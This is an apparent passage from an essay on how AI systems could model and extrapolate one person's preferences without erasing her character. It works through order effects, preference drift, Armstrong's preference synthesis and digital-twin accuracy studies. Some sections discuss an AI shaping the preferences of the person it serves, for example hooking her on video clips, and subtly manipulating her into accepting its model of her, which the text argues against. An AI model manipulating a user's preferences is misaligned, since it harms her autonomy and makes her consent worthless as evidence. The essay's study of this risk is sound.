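The order matters here only for someone who is fairly undecided. A woman who starts at 0.7 ends at 0.8 in either order, and one who starts at 0.3 ends at 0.2. Real people may be similar. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people who had chosen between two options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. Whatever an undecided person tries first therefore has an advantage, and the details of an extrapolation,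 such as the order of events, affect the result most where the person's character is least settled.

An AI can at least check for the problem by running the extrapolation with the arguments in different orders. It can't run them all, since ten arguments have more than 3.6 million orders, but a few hundred random ones would show roughly how often each outcome occurs. If half end at 0.8 and half at 0.2, the AI still has to decide what to do, and averaging them gives 0.5, the outlook she had before she heard any arguments.

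### Carlsmith's open sea

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) criticises the view that people should value whatever idealised versions of themselves would value. In one of his examples, an altruist learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. He would call this a kind of brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards he would say it had opened his eyes. If there is no truth about value apart from his own idealised attitudes, nothing else settles whether a proper idealisation includes reading the novel. Carlsmith concludes from problems like this that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions, and have to create themselves instead.

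The idealised self's approval isn't enough to justify the procedure that produced him. A procedure that brainwashed someone into wanting only paperclips could easily make him grateful for it too, so Carlsmith argues that self-ratification is too easy to achieve. More checks don't solve this. Even if ten copies of the person had to spend a thousand years approving each step of his reasoning, he could still ask why not a hundred copies or a billion years, and who checks the copies.

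Carlsmith still accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, as Fred did about the box, and that they can choose how much to trust different imaginary versions of themselves. He trusts a version of himself who can travel anywhere and see other people's lives vividly, but who is not much smarter than he is. He has much less trust in a version with a galaxy-sized brain, because it would pursue things it couldn't explain to him. A friend worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that "your counterfactual self does not bind you," so the friend is free to reject that self.

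If this is right, an AI that shows Mara the bold woman she could become has given her information about one possible future, and she can decide whether to defer to that woman. This works for Mara because the AI can ask her, but it gives less guidance to an AI that has to act for someone it can't consult. Carlsmith also admits he hasn't worked out how a choice can create a standard without being arbitrary.

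### Whether the paths meet again

The best reason to expect different orders to lead to the same place comes from how ideal reasoners handle evidence. Suppose someone is deciding whether a claim $H$ is true and learns two facts, $A$ and $B$. By Bayes' rule, her final odds are

$$\frac{P(H\mid A,B)}{P(\neg H\mid A,B)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\cdot\frac{P(A,B\mid H)}{P(A,B\mid \neg H)}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which fact she learned first. The woman in the toy model violates this rule because she stops listening to one argument once the other has persuaded her. A more capable version of her would remember both and weigh them again together. Extrapolation is supposed to improve people's reasoning, so it should remove many order effects.

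The possible selves can also be useful without agreeing on everything. Carlsmith grants that very few of his would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so doing either would be a mistake. A comment on *On the limits of idealized values* adds that a person might change in small steps, with the self at each step approving the next, at least until she has dealt with whatever is most obviously wrong. Carlsmith finds this reasonable for choosing whom to trust, though Gandhi's example suggests that she should also track how much she has changed overall.

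However, Bayes' rule applies only to beliefs. It guarantees that a well-informed Mara will reach the same estimate of a beginner's chance of freezing whatever order she learned things in, but no similar rule determines how much she should mind being watched. Carlsmith argues more generally that if people can't learn what to want for its own sake from imperfect knowledge, they won't learn it from perfect knowledge either.

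The LessWrong post *CEV* (short for coherent extrapolated volition) gives a reason to expect more disagreement as choices move further from everyday life. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, and how polite or kind each of them is has little to do with ideology. If each could redesign the universe, the result would depend heavily on ideology and hardly at all on their everyday characters. The post is about different people, but the same may well be true of one person's possible selves. The adventurous and the settled version of a woman would probably agree on how to treat a waiter, but they might disagree completely about what to do with the next fifty years.

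Convergence could also erase everyone's personality. If every order leads Mara to the same self, the extrapolation is stable and gives a definite answer about her. But if every order also leads her sister and Fred to that self, the answer depends on the procedure and hardly at all on the person it started from.

### When the AI changes the person it serves

In all these cases the present self could still look at the result and refuse it, but an AI that advises someone every day may change her while it is trying to learn what she wants. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. They also cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised. Political attitudes are closer to character than expressed emotions are, though neither is the same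 as character.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide a formal framework for this problem, which Kanwal and Tran summarise. It extends the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which the current state and an agent's action determine how likely each next state is. In a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, the state includes the person's preferences $\theta_t$ as well as the state of the world $s_t$, so the AI's action $a_t$ can affect both:

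$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim T(\,\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The AI's designers then have to decide whether to use the ratings of the person as she was at the start, as she is at each moment, or as she is at the end.

Suppose an AI plans Mara's evenings for ten weeks. She could keep reading, which she rates at 6 a week. She could watch short video clips, which she would rate at 2 in the first week and at 9 after that, once she was hooked. Or she could take a music course, which she would rate at 4 for three weeks and at 8 once she had learned to hear more in the music.

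| Plan | Rated by Mara as she is at the start | Rated by Mara as she is each week | Rated by Mara as she is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading as usual | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Short clips | 20 | 83 | 90 |
| Music course | 40 | 68 | 80 |

If the ratings at the start count, the AI keeps her reading for ever, even if she might have come to love music. Methods that infer what people want from their past behaviour tend to do this, which Kanwal and Tran call lock-in. If the weekly ratings count, as they roughly do for a system that recommends whatever is most engaging, the AI gets her hooked on clips. If the final ratings count, it pushes her towards clips even more strongly. According to Kanwal and Tran, training on human feedback favours these later or retrospective judgements.

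A *myopic* AI, which considers only the coming week, would have no incentive to change Mara, but it would choose reading every time and never start the course. No rule in the table picks the music, although Mara might choose it if she thought carefully about all three.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a much more cautious rule, under which a plan must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. The clips and the music course both fail because the present Mara would rather read. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend it in many real situations.

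### Limiting influence over time

*Constructive Alignment* is Kanwal and Tran's own proposal. They argue that an AI can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so designers should govern how it does so. The AI would try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

- Her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values shouldn't come into lasting conflict.
- She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
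- The AI should change her preferences only so much.
- Factual errors that affect her preferences shouldn't grow.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third bears most directly on drift. It compares the AI's policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$, which might be to leave her mostly alone, and measures how far apart her expected preferences would be at each time:

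$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \Delta_\theta(t)\le\delta_{\max},\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t)\le B$$

$\delta_{\max}$ limits a person's distance from the baseline at each moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. Limiting distance is a much better defence against drift, because a hundred tiny pushes together can't exceed the limit. It also allows for growth that would have happened anyway, since the baseline moves as she ages.

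The budget $B$ works less well because it counts a change again at every moment the change lasts. If $B$ is 2 and the AI has made Mara bolder by 0.1, the budget runs out after 20 weeks. To stay within it for longer, the AI would have to make her timid again, even if she was delighted with the change.

Using expected preferences also misses some kinds of influence. Take the woman at 0.5 who hasn't yet heard either argument, and suppose the baseline is to tell her nothing. If an AI tossed a coin to decide which argument to present first, her expected outlook would still be 0.5, so the formula would give a value of zero for the AI's influence. Yet she would end up 0.3 away from where she started either way. Averaging the distances instead of the preferences would fix this.

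The other constraints don't prevent this. Both arguments could be entirely true, so her factual errors needn't grow. She would also endorse the result afterwards, because Kanwal and Tran have the person judge by her final preferences, which the AI has shaped. The Mara who got hooked on clips would approve of them. Her endorsement matters only if the limit on influence has already kept her close to the woman she would otherwise have been.

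Kanwal and Tran leave open choices that matter a great deal, including how to measure distance, what limits to set and which baseline to use. They suggest comparing an AI tutor's influence with a human tutor's. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose life is already going badly, such as an addict, because it would count her recovery as excessive influence. Choosing a better baseline for her means deciding in which of her possible futures she is most herself.

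## Building a model of one person's preferences that keeps the person

An AI could avoid choosing among a person's possible futures by working only from what she wants now. It would correct her factual mistakes and resolve her contradictions without ever asking what she would want after ten years of argument. Armstrong set out such a plan in a 2019 research agenda and explained it in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The AI first finds the pieces of a person's preferences in the way she thinks. It then combines them into a *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes she prefers.

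Armstrong calls this function $U_H$, for a human $H$ at about one moment in her life. He says the AI constructs it, because he doubts that anyone has one true set of preferences to discover. He wanted an adequate result more than an elegant one. He put the chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI at 10% or somewhat more.

### From passing thoughts to a utility function

The model of a person's preferences is built from *partial preferences*. For example, a woman wondering whether to invite a friend to a film has a mental model that contains the film, herself and the friend, and leaves out nearly everything else. She compares two versions of the evening that differ only in whether the friend comes, and prefers one of them. The strength of her feeling gives the preference a *weight*.

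Armstrong admits that he chose to assume preferences are located in such models. He needs some assumption because, as he and Mindermann had shown, behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants. His assumption also works when people lie. If a guest praises the cooking while imagining a better dinner elsewhere, his preference is in what he imagines.

At any moment a person has only a few such comparisons in mind, far too few to describe her. The AI gets more by working out how she would answer *one-step hypotheticals*, questions that take her only a short way from her everyday experience. It could ask her to suppose that her family lived in space, but it shouldn't describe life in space for an hour first, because that could talk her into wishes she never had. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations. She can say how she would treat conscious plants, for example,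 but they may no longer be plants in the sense she understands.

One-step questions probably protect personality more than anything else in the plan, because without a chain of modelled selves, Mara can't drift from one to the next. But if Mara wants to believe whatever a convincing argument supports, the AI could take that as permission to model her after a thousand arguments, which would bring the chain back. Armstrong therefore counts a conditional wish only if its condition could be met by a short piece of information that is unlikely to manipulate her.

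Next, the AI has to find out what her thoughts refer to. Armstrong suggests using each idea's *web of connotations*, the other ideas that usually accompany it. Suppose she prefers "natural" food. It may be unclear what counts as natural on a space station, but she associates the word with food that is healthy, traditional and produced without pollution. Those ideas are easier to apply there.

The AI then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations she has never considered. For example, a fear of being mugged in one alley becomes an aversion to violence and theft anywhere. The AI also removes her factual errors. If she wants to date a man because she wrongly thinks he would make her happy and respected, the AI keeps her wishes for happiness and respect but steers her away from him. Finally, it puts the preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight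 and adds them up. Armstrong expects most contradictions to be manageable, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for example, can do charity work and play aggressive games online.

Extending a person's preferences to new cases is hard. Someone who cares about suffering has feelings about dogs and perhaps about fish, but an AI can't work out whether a computer program can suffer by grouping those feelings together. Two people who feel the same about dogs might reach different answers about programs, and how each would reason about the question is part of that person's personality.

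Armstrong argues that even a rough approximation to $U_H$ would rule out the worst results. For example, an AI that ended all human contact because contact sometimes hurts would violate preferences nearly everyone has. This is a good argument about avoiding disasters, but it gives little reason to think a rough model would preserve someone's personality. A model could protect Mara from loneliness and pain without capturing anything that distinguishes her from her sister.

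### Wishes that change the weights

In Armstrong's plan, a meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of the preferences beneath it. Suppose Mara's attraction to the interpreting job has a weight of 4 and her dislike of audiences has a weight of 5, so she refuses the job. If she also wishes, with a weight of 2, that she minded audiences less, the AI can reduce the 5 to 3, and $U_H$ will favour accepting. If that wish had a weight of only 0.5, the dislike would fall to 4.5, and $U_H$ would still favour refusing. How far the AI reduces her timidity therefore depends on how much she wants to be rid of it.

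Armstrong worked through this kind of reweighting in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which describes an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The procedure still has to assign numbers to both, and its default rule arbitrarily makes an egg valuable at some points along the belt. But the robot also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, strong enough to delete these values. Nobody seems to have run the whole procedure on a person, which would require an AI that could work out someone's mental models from her brain or her words.

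A person might have a similar gap in her preferences and no opinion about how to fill it. The default rule would then produce a wish that would be hard to tell apart from one of her own quirks.

The strength of the robot's preferences varies each time someone asks about them. Another of its meta-preferences is that the AI should subtract each preference's standard deviation from its average weight. This would misrepresent moody people, even though it looks like sensible caution. Say Mara's wish to perform has an average weight of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, while her wish for a quiet week has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. After the subtraction, performing has a weight of 2 and quiet a weight of 3. Because her boldness varies, the AI would treat her as someone who prefers quiet.

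*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a reply to the agenda, is more doubtful about meta-preferences in general. It argues that people often give advice about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if an AI followed it, so each extra layer of such reasoning makes the result less trustworthy. It also argues that the plan has too many hand-designed parts, and points to image recognition, where researchers spent a long time designing features by hand before much larger models with almost none of them did better.

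A large model might well predict Mara more accurately than Armstrong's procedure. But accurate prediction doesn't reveal which part of the model represents her wishes, as noted in the reply itself. The discussion below it compares someone who wants to stay healthy with someone who wants every organ to stay as it is. At present they want much the same things, but with better technology the first might be happy to become a cyborg. So an AI that described Mara perfectly, cell by cell, would still have to find the level of description at which she cares about things.

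### Ten hours of generosity and reading

Armstrong wants less poverty in the world and a lower risk of human extinction. He would accept working on only one of these if that were the best use of his efforts. He also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, but he would complain about never reading again, however generous he had become.

Less poverty and less risk are preferences about the world. Being generous and being a reader are *identity preferences*, which are about what sort of being he is. He likewise separates his wish to understand black holes from his wish that somebody should understand them. He considers identity preferences more fragile, so he adds up preferences about the world but combines identity preferences with a *smooth minimum*, which is high only if none of them does badly. For generosity ($G$) and reading ($R$), with utilities $U_G$ and $U_R$ and weights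 $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_R$, it is

$$U=\frac{\lambda_G\,e^{-U_G}}{e^{-U_G}+e^{-U_R}}\,U_G+\frac{\lambda_R\,e^{-U_R}}{e^{-U_G}+e^{-U_R}}\,U_R$$

Because $e^{-U}$ is large when $U$ is small, the formula depends mostly on whichever preference is doing worse.

Suppose someone has ten free hours, and each hour spent on generosity or reading adds 1 to the utility for that activity. Generosity has a weight of 1.2 and reading has a weight of 1.

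| Hours of generosity | Hours of reading | Weighted sum | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 10.4 | 2.41 |
| 4.8 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 5.54 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.0 | 5.50 |
| 8 | 2 | 11.6 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.0 | 0.00 |

The weighted sum is highest when she spends all ten hours on generosity, though she cares about it only 20% more than about reading. An AI that maximised the sum on her behalf would have her give up reading because of a slight preference. The smooth minimum is almost zero at that allocation and highest near an even split.

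With equal weights, the peak is at exactly five hours of generosity. Oddly, raising generosity's weight to 1.2 lowers it to about 4.8 hours, and a weight of 2 lowers it to about 4.5. The formula counts the smaller utility more heavily, so slightly reducing the time for generosity makes the term with the larger multiplier count for more of the total, which more than makes up for the lost time. The effect also depends on the units. If one unit of utility took ten hours instead of one, a weight of 1.2 would raise generosity to about 5.2 hours.

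Armstrong has also suggested adjusting the importance of an identity preference by changing its zero point. If no generosity counted as −2 instead of 0, equal weights would lead to six hours of generosity and four of reading. Caring more about generosity would then lead to more of it, as one would expect.

He would also consider moving the zero point when a person disowns part of her identity, because he thinks such preferences are key parts of who she is even if she disapproves of them. If she wishes she weren't such a bookworm, the AI could count no reading at all as 4 instead of 0, and she would still read for three hours. That seems right for the bookworm but less attractive for Fred, who hopes to lose his hatred altogether, because a rule that protects every part of an identity would leave him with some of it.

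The smooth minimum can also misrepresent people whose lives are lopsided. A pianist who practises for nine of her ten free hours, and wants to, would get something close to an even split between the piano and her other interests. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, a short post written in preparation for the agenda, Armstrong proposes that the AI should copy how people trade one preference against another, instead of choosing a sum or a smooth minimum for them. The pianist might happily give up her last hour of reading for more practice, while Armstrong would refuse. The AI would need to know these exchange rates in many imaginary situations, including some unlike her present life, so this method relies more on the hypothetical questions.

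People may not know these exchange rates in advance, either. The toy model adds a second robot that sorts the same objects. The first robot doesn't mind which of them does the work if it is asked beforehand, but halfway through it wants to have done at least as much as the other, and it stops minding only once it has caught up. Mara might similarly say that she doesn't care whether she or an AI translates her grandmother's letters, then find that she does once the AI has finished half of them. In the toy model, the procedure uses the later answer if the robot has a strong meta-preference for trusting its future judgement.

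### What Armstrong's model may leave out

Armstrong acknowledges that the plan has limits, one of which is the choice of time period. If the AI models Mara over a single afternoon, $U_H$ may reflect a passing urge, and an hour of irritation with her sister could become a lasting preference. Averaging over several years would correct that but leave more room for drift and manipulation.

Correcting someone's factual errors also doesn't make her good. Armstrong says that if a person is bigoted or selfish, an honest $U_H$ will be too, unless the bigotry rests on a factual error or she has meta-preferences against it. If the aim is for the model to stay true to her character, this result is a success, even if it is unwelcome.

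A harder problem is that people tend to reject values because someone else has imposed them. Even if an AI built an excellent $U_H$, Mara might reject it because she doesn't want a machine telling her what she wants. Armstrong suggests involving her in building it, so that she can object to parts of it along the way. He also raises the possibility that the AI might subtly manipulate her into accepting $U_H$, if it were safe enough. But then her agreement would no longer be evidence that the AI had understood her correctly. Letting her change the model seems much better, even if she makes some changes just to be contrary.

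Some people also regard growth as part of who they are. Armstrong expects people's values to settle as they gain more control over their own minds, and is unsure how to accommodate someone who wants her values to keep developing. She could still learn skills and facts, and some factual learning resembles moral growth. For example, she might become an anarchist if she learned that anarchism makes people flourish. The AI could also make her values less selfish on a fixed schedule, but Armstrong considers that cheating, because she would already know what her values would become. Leaving part of her values free to change would be more genuine, but a system trying to maximise anything will do so less efficiently if its aim keeps changing.

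The most disturbing case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution*, which describes a future where people can run their minds as software and engineers can separate out individual abilities. Someone might then hire one module to do her accounts and another to put her thoughts into words, because they do these things better than she can. Armstrong worries that people could keep replacing their abilities this way until nothing of them remains, even while every preference they expressed was satisfied.

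Preferences about the world wouldn't prevent this, because the accounts are correct whoever does them. An identity preference could prevent it, if Mara cares that she herself writes to her sister and decides whom to forgive. But people rarely think about keeping abilities that nobody has offered to replace, so the AI might have to ask about each one. Armstrong isn't certain that identity preferences and meta-preferences can capture all of a person's identity.

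His later work addresses what happens when the concepts in a preference stop fitting the world. In another interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he calls this *model splintering*. Physicists once based theories on the ether, a substance thought to fill space, and had to carry their older results into a new framework when they gave it up. Relativity slightly changed the concept of energy, but the new concept is clearly continuous with the old one. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept from an old framework to a new one in this way.

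The toy robot faces a small version of this problem when purple cubes arrive on the belt. It could ignore them, count each as partly a red cube, or put them in a new bin. Mara's idea of herself as a translator could splinter in the same way once machines write all the first drafts. An AI could decide that checking drafts isn't translating and look for other work for her, count it as half translating, or treat it as a new occupation about which she has no preferences yet. Each choice fits everything she has thought so far but leads to a different life, so here the AI does have to extrapolate.

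### Whether one number can represent her

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to utility functions as a target. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a bare ranking of outcomes loses what those values mean. Two women may both decline a party, one because going would be disloyal to an absent friend and the other because it would be vulgar. An AI that stores only the ranking can't tell which of them would go to the next party.

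They also point out that some values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that a person has no common scale on which to compare them. Suppose Mara can't decide between translating novels and interpreting, and a small pay rise for interpreting doesn't settle the matter. It would if she were indifferent, so she isn't indifferent but hasn't ranked the two.

A utility function has to give each option a single number. If a woman is choosing between translating novels and interpreting, and both score 6, any pay rise for one breaks the tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention ranges as one alternative. If translating is worth 4 to 8 to her and interpreting 5 to 7, a pay rise worth 0.5 moves interpreting to 5.5 to 7.5. The ranges still overlap, so the AI would leave the choice to her. If she is someone who can be torn between two lives, ranges preserve that trait, which a single number would erase.

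Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he wants a utility function for its stability, because an agent without one loses value pointlessly and comes under pressure to acquire one. He doesn't claim that people already have one. A trader could charge the pizza eater with circular preferences a penny for each swap, and she would keep paying to get back to the topping she started with. Armstrong thinks that as people learn to alter their own minds, such pressures will push their preferences into some consistent form. He would rather start with a good form than let their preferences settle into whichever comes first. A utility function is also easier to extend to new situations.

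The argument from lost value is convincing for circular preferences but much weaker for gaps. Mara could lose out by swapping a well-paid novel for an interpreting job she can't compare with it, then swapping that job for a badly paid novel. She can avoid this without ranking novels against interpreting if she remembers what she gave up and refuses to end with something worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that agents can avoid exploitation without the full coherence of a utility function.

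Armstrong's position contains some tension. He doesn't want to refine a person's preferences until they are all consistent, which philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, because very simple preferences reach that state most easily and different minds could lose what distinguishes them on the way. But he also requires a complete ranking, which loses something too, including what the person leaves undecided. His function can at least depend on history as well as outcomes, so it can include loyalty to the dead or a promise to a friend.

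Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI follow the ideal of a good assistant, with standards negotiated by everyone affected. A good assistant can handle Mara's letters for years without ranking her possible lives, and would ask her about the conference job. The proposal is most useful while she can answer. If she were unconscious, a good assistant would need something like Armstrong's partial preferences to work out what she would want. Other people would also help set the standards, and they might expect an assistant to encourage timid clients or to leave them alone.

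### Other ways to stay close

Armstrong's plan preserves the person's personality mainly by extrapolating very little. Designers who want advice from a wiser Mara have to let the modelled Mara change, so they need other limits on how she changes.

They could use one of the formulas for trait distance to put a *cap* on how far a modelled Mara can be from her present self, or subtract a *penalty* from her score that grows with the distance. Suppose the AI scores three modelled Maras on their judgement. The first knows a beginner's real chance of freezing, and scores 3 at a distance of 0.1. The second has practised for a year, and scores 6 at 0.9. The third has spent ten years on stage, and scores 9 at 2.4. With a cap of 1.5, the AI consults the second. It makes the same choice with a penalty of 3 per unit of distance, which gives totals of 2.7, 3.3 and 1.8. But if the third Mara scored 20,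 her total would be 12.8 and the AI would choose her. Under a penalty, unlike a cap, enough wisdom can make up for any loss of character. The cap's weakness is that judgement tends to improve with experience, so the AI will usually pick a self close to the limit.

The present self could also have a veto over the AI's proposals. This would protect her if the AI misread her, but it doesn't mean that the AI should carry out every order. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, then grants it once Fred tells it to stop answering back. Yudkowsky doesn't think this would help Fred, and he sees little moral difference between killing someone with a genie and killing him with a bullet.

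His own rule, which he illustrated with the cheesecake, gives distant selves more power to warn than to command. For example, if a command lost half its force with each unit of distance and a warning lost half with every four, then at a distance of four a command would keep a sixteenth of its force and a warning would keep half.

This works only if the AI can tell a warning from a command. "Don't refuse the job" sounds like a warning, but if Mara can only accept or refuse, it is an order to accept. Yudkowsky partly deals with this by asking how much of the future a wish rules out. Steering towards one narrow possibility requires much more agreement than ruling one out. The rule is therefore most useful when a person has many options, and helps little when there are only two.

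| Design | Likeness test | Acceptance test | Advice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on distance | Passes, by the measure used for the cap | Can fail | The adviser stays like her but may lack experience |
| Penalty on distance | Fails if the gain in judgement is large enough | Can fail | The adviser can be wise and a stranger to her |
| Present self's veto | Can fail, if she agrees to change | Passes, if the explanation was fair | She may block good advice |
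| Distant selves mainly warn | Distant selves fail, but have limited power | Warnings may be impossible to explain | Keeps warnings but loses much positive advice |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Mostly passes | Can fail, since people resist imposed answers | Covers what she already cares about |

A cap can fail the acceptance test because small differences in character can lead to large differences in plans. A Mara with a year's practice might want to sell the house and move nearer the conference centres, and the real Mara might hear her reasons and still say no. Armstrong's synthesis does well on likeness, but under the advice test it has the fault that Noggle's opera example exposed, because a one-step question can't reveal a love of music that Mara would acquire only by hearing a lot of it.

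The veto and the warnings can work together. An AI could act for Mara only if she agrees and none of her distant selves strongly objects. If each check independently blocked 30% of good proposals, only 49% would get through. That is a lot to lose for safety, and waiting isn't always neutral. Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the question open and call a programmer when it finds a person's wishes too chaotic to predict. But if the agency needs an answer by Friday, leaving the question open has the same effect as refusing the job.

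## What language models of individuals can and cannot show

An AI can't limit how far Mara's character changes until it has a reasonably accurate model of Mara as she is. Researchers now build such models by giving a language model information about a particular person and having it answer as that person would. It is easy to read too much into the results, because three different tasks look alike:

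- *Simulation* is predicting what a person would say now. A simulation of Mara should predict that she will turn down the conference job.
- *Personality alignment* is giving an assistant a personality like its user's. Mara's assistant might write to the agency in her own quiet, careful manner.
- *Extrapolation*, as before, concerns what she would want under changed conditions, for example whether Mara would still refuse after a year of practice.

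Only extrapolation involves a changed Mara. A perfect simulation of her would refuse the job, which she can do without any help.

### Predicting what people say now

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate the person. The model and the people answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The model chose the person's answer 69% of the time. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time. The model therefore matched people's answers 85% as often as they matched their own.

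A model can guess a good deal from a few facts about someone. Models given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same scale, so the interview closed about half of the gap between a demographic guess and the person's own consistency.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released a similar public dataset in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and choices, then repeated some of the questions two weeks later. A *digital twin*, a language model given one person's answers, predicted that person's responses to questions it had not been shown. The twins were 72% accurate, while people matched their own earlier answers with 82% accuracy. Random answers scored as high as 59% because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and people's own consistency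 is 1, the twins scored about 0.56.

Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025). The 500 answers hardly improved accuracy. The full twins were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for twins with only demographic facts and 73.4% for a model with no information about the person.

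| Test | Demographic facts only | Rich personal data | The same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews (2024) | about 58% | 69% | 81% |
| 500 questions (2025) | – | 72% | 82% |
| 19 new studies (2025) | 74.6% | 74.8% | – |
| Interviews and surveys, newer model (2026) | 61% | 73% | 80% |

The percentages can be compared only within a row, because the first and last rows count exact matches while the middle two give credit for near misses.

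A model can predict a person's answers with high accuracy just by knowing how people in general answer. Suppose people's average agreement, on a scale of 1 to 5, is 4.5 with "I like music", 2.5 with "I enjoy speaking in public" and 1 with "I would steal from a friend". A model that predicted those averages for everyone would correlate strongly with Mara's answers across the three statements, though it contained no information about her. Peng and colleagues therefore took each question separately and correlated the twins' answers with the real ones across people. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with about 0.15 using only demographic facts. At a correlation of 0.20, knowing a twin's answer would reduce the uncertainty about the person's own answer, measured as a standard deviation, by only 2%.

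Newer models do better, at least on the older survey. In 2026, Park and colleagues reran their simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. When the simulations were given only a person's demographic facts, their answers matched a generic model's 75% of the time and the person's own 61% of the time. When they were given her interview and survey answers, they matched the generic model's answers 64% of the time and hers 73%.

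How well a model predicts a person's answers probably depends as much on the type of question as on the model. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly state the answer to about one survey question in ten, and give some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. The 19 new studies often asked about things the twins' data didn't cover. Questions about a life Mara has never led are more like the questions in those studies, so their poorer results are a better guide to what an AI could work out about her.

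### A model that is already too far from her

Park and colleagues also had the simulations fill in a Big Five questionnaire, which was scored from 1 to 5. The best-informed simulations were off from a person's own scores by an average of 0.47 points per trait. Guessing the sample's average score for everybody would be off by 0.65 points, and when people filled in the questionnaire twice, their scores differed by 0.30 points.

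If scores and these errors are both roughly bell-shaped, the simulation is typically wrong by about 0.7 standard deviations per trait, which is about as much as people change in 12 years. With the traits weighted equally, the simulated person is at a distance of about 1.6 from the real one. A cap of 1.5 on change would reject the AI's model of the present Mara before the AI had extrapolated anything. Part of the 1.6 is noise in the questionnaire, since people who retake it typically score about 1.0 away from their first result.

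An AI could instead compare its extrapolated Mara with its own simulation of her as she is now. Shared errors would cancel out, but the comparison would only show how much the two versions differ, and both could be poor likenesses of Mara.

### Twins more rational than their originals

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) rightly treats some loss as unavoidable. It describes every twin as lossy by design, because no set of answers fully captures a person. Random losses would mostly make a twin vague, but the known losses shift it in the same direction that extrapolation is supposed to.

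One task in *Twin-2K-500* shows people a high or a low number, then asks them how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People's guesses shift towards the number they saw, but almost 99% of the twins gave the right answer, 54. In another task, the best strategy is to bet on the most likely outcome every time. Only about 30% of people chose that strategy, while all of the twins did. A twin of Fred might well ask for box B, because the model behind it has information that Fred lacks.

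In the 2026 rerun, rich personal data reduced seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured, by 46% to 64%. The exception was *hyper-rationality*, the tendency to choose what earns the most money in economic games more often than people do. No prompt-based simulation predicted a person's choices in these games more closely than the sample's average choice did.

A hyper-rational twin, meaning a model of a person that reasons more rationally than she does, both simulates her and extrapolates from her. It leaves out some of her apparent errors before anyone has decided whether they are errors or part of her character. If Mara weighs losses heavily and her twin doesn't, an AI that studied the twin would miss her caution and so couldn't preserve it.

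Simulations also make people's opinions fit their political ideology more closely than they really do. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 in simulations given demographic facts, and 0.38 in those given the most information. A simulation of a conservative with one or two firmly held liberal opinions may therefore omit them, even though her friends might mention those opinions first when describing her.

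### Patients who can no longer answer

These distortions matter most when nobody can ask the real person. The bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor*, a language model adapted to one patient using her own words and records. If she could no longer make decisions, her doctors and relatives could consult it about which treatment she would choose.

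Predicting a patient's choice is simulation if she once considered it and had a view. Often she won't have, and the predictor then has to extrapolate what she would have said after learning her diagnosis and imagining life with it.

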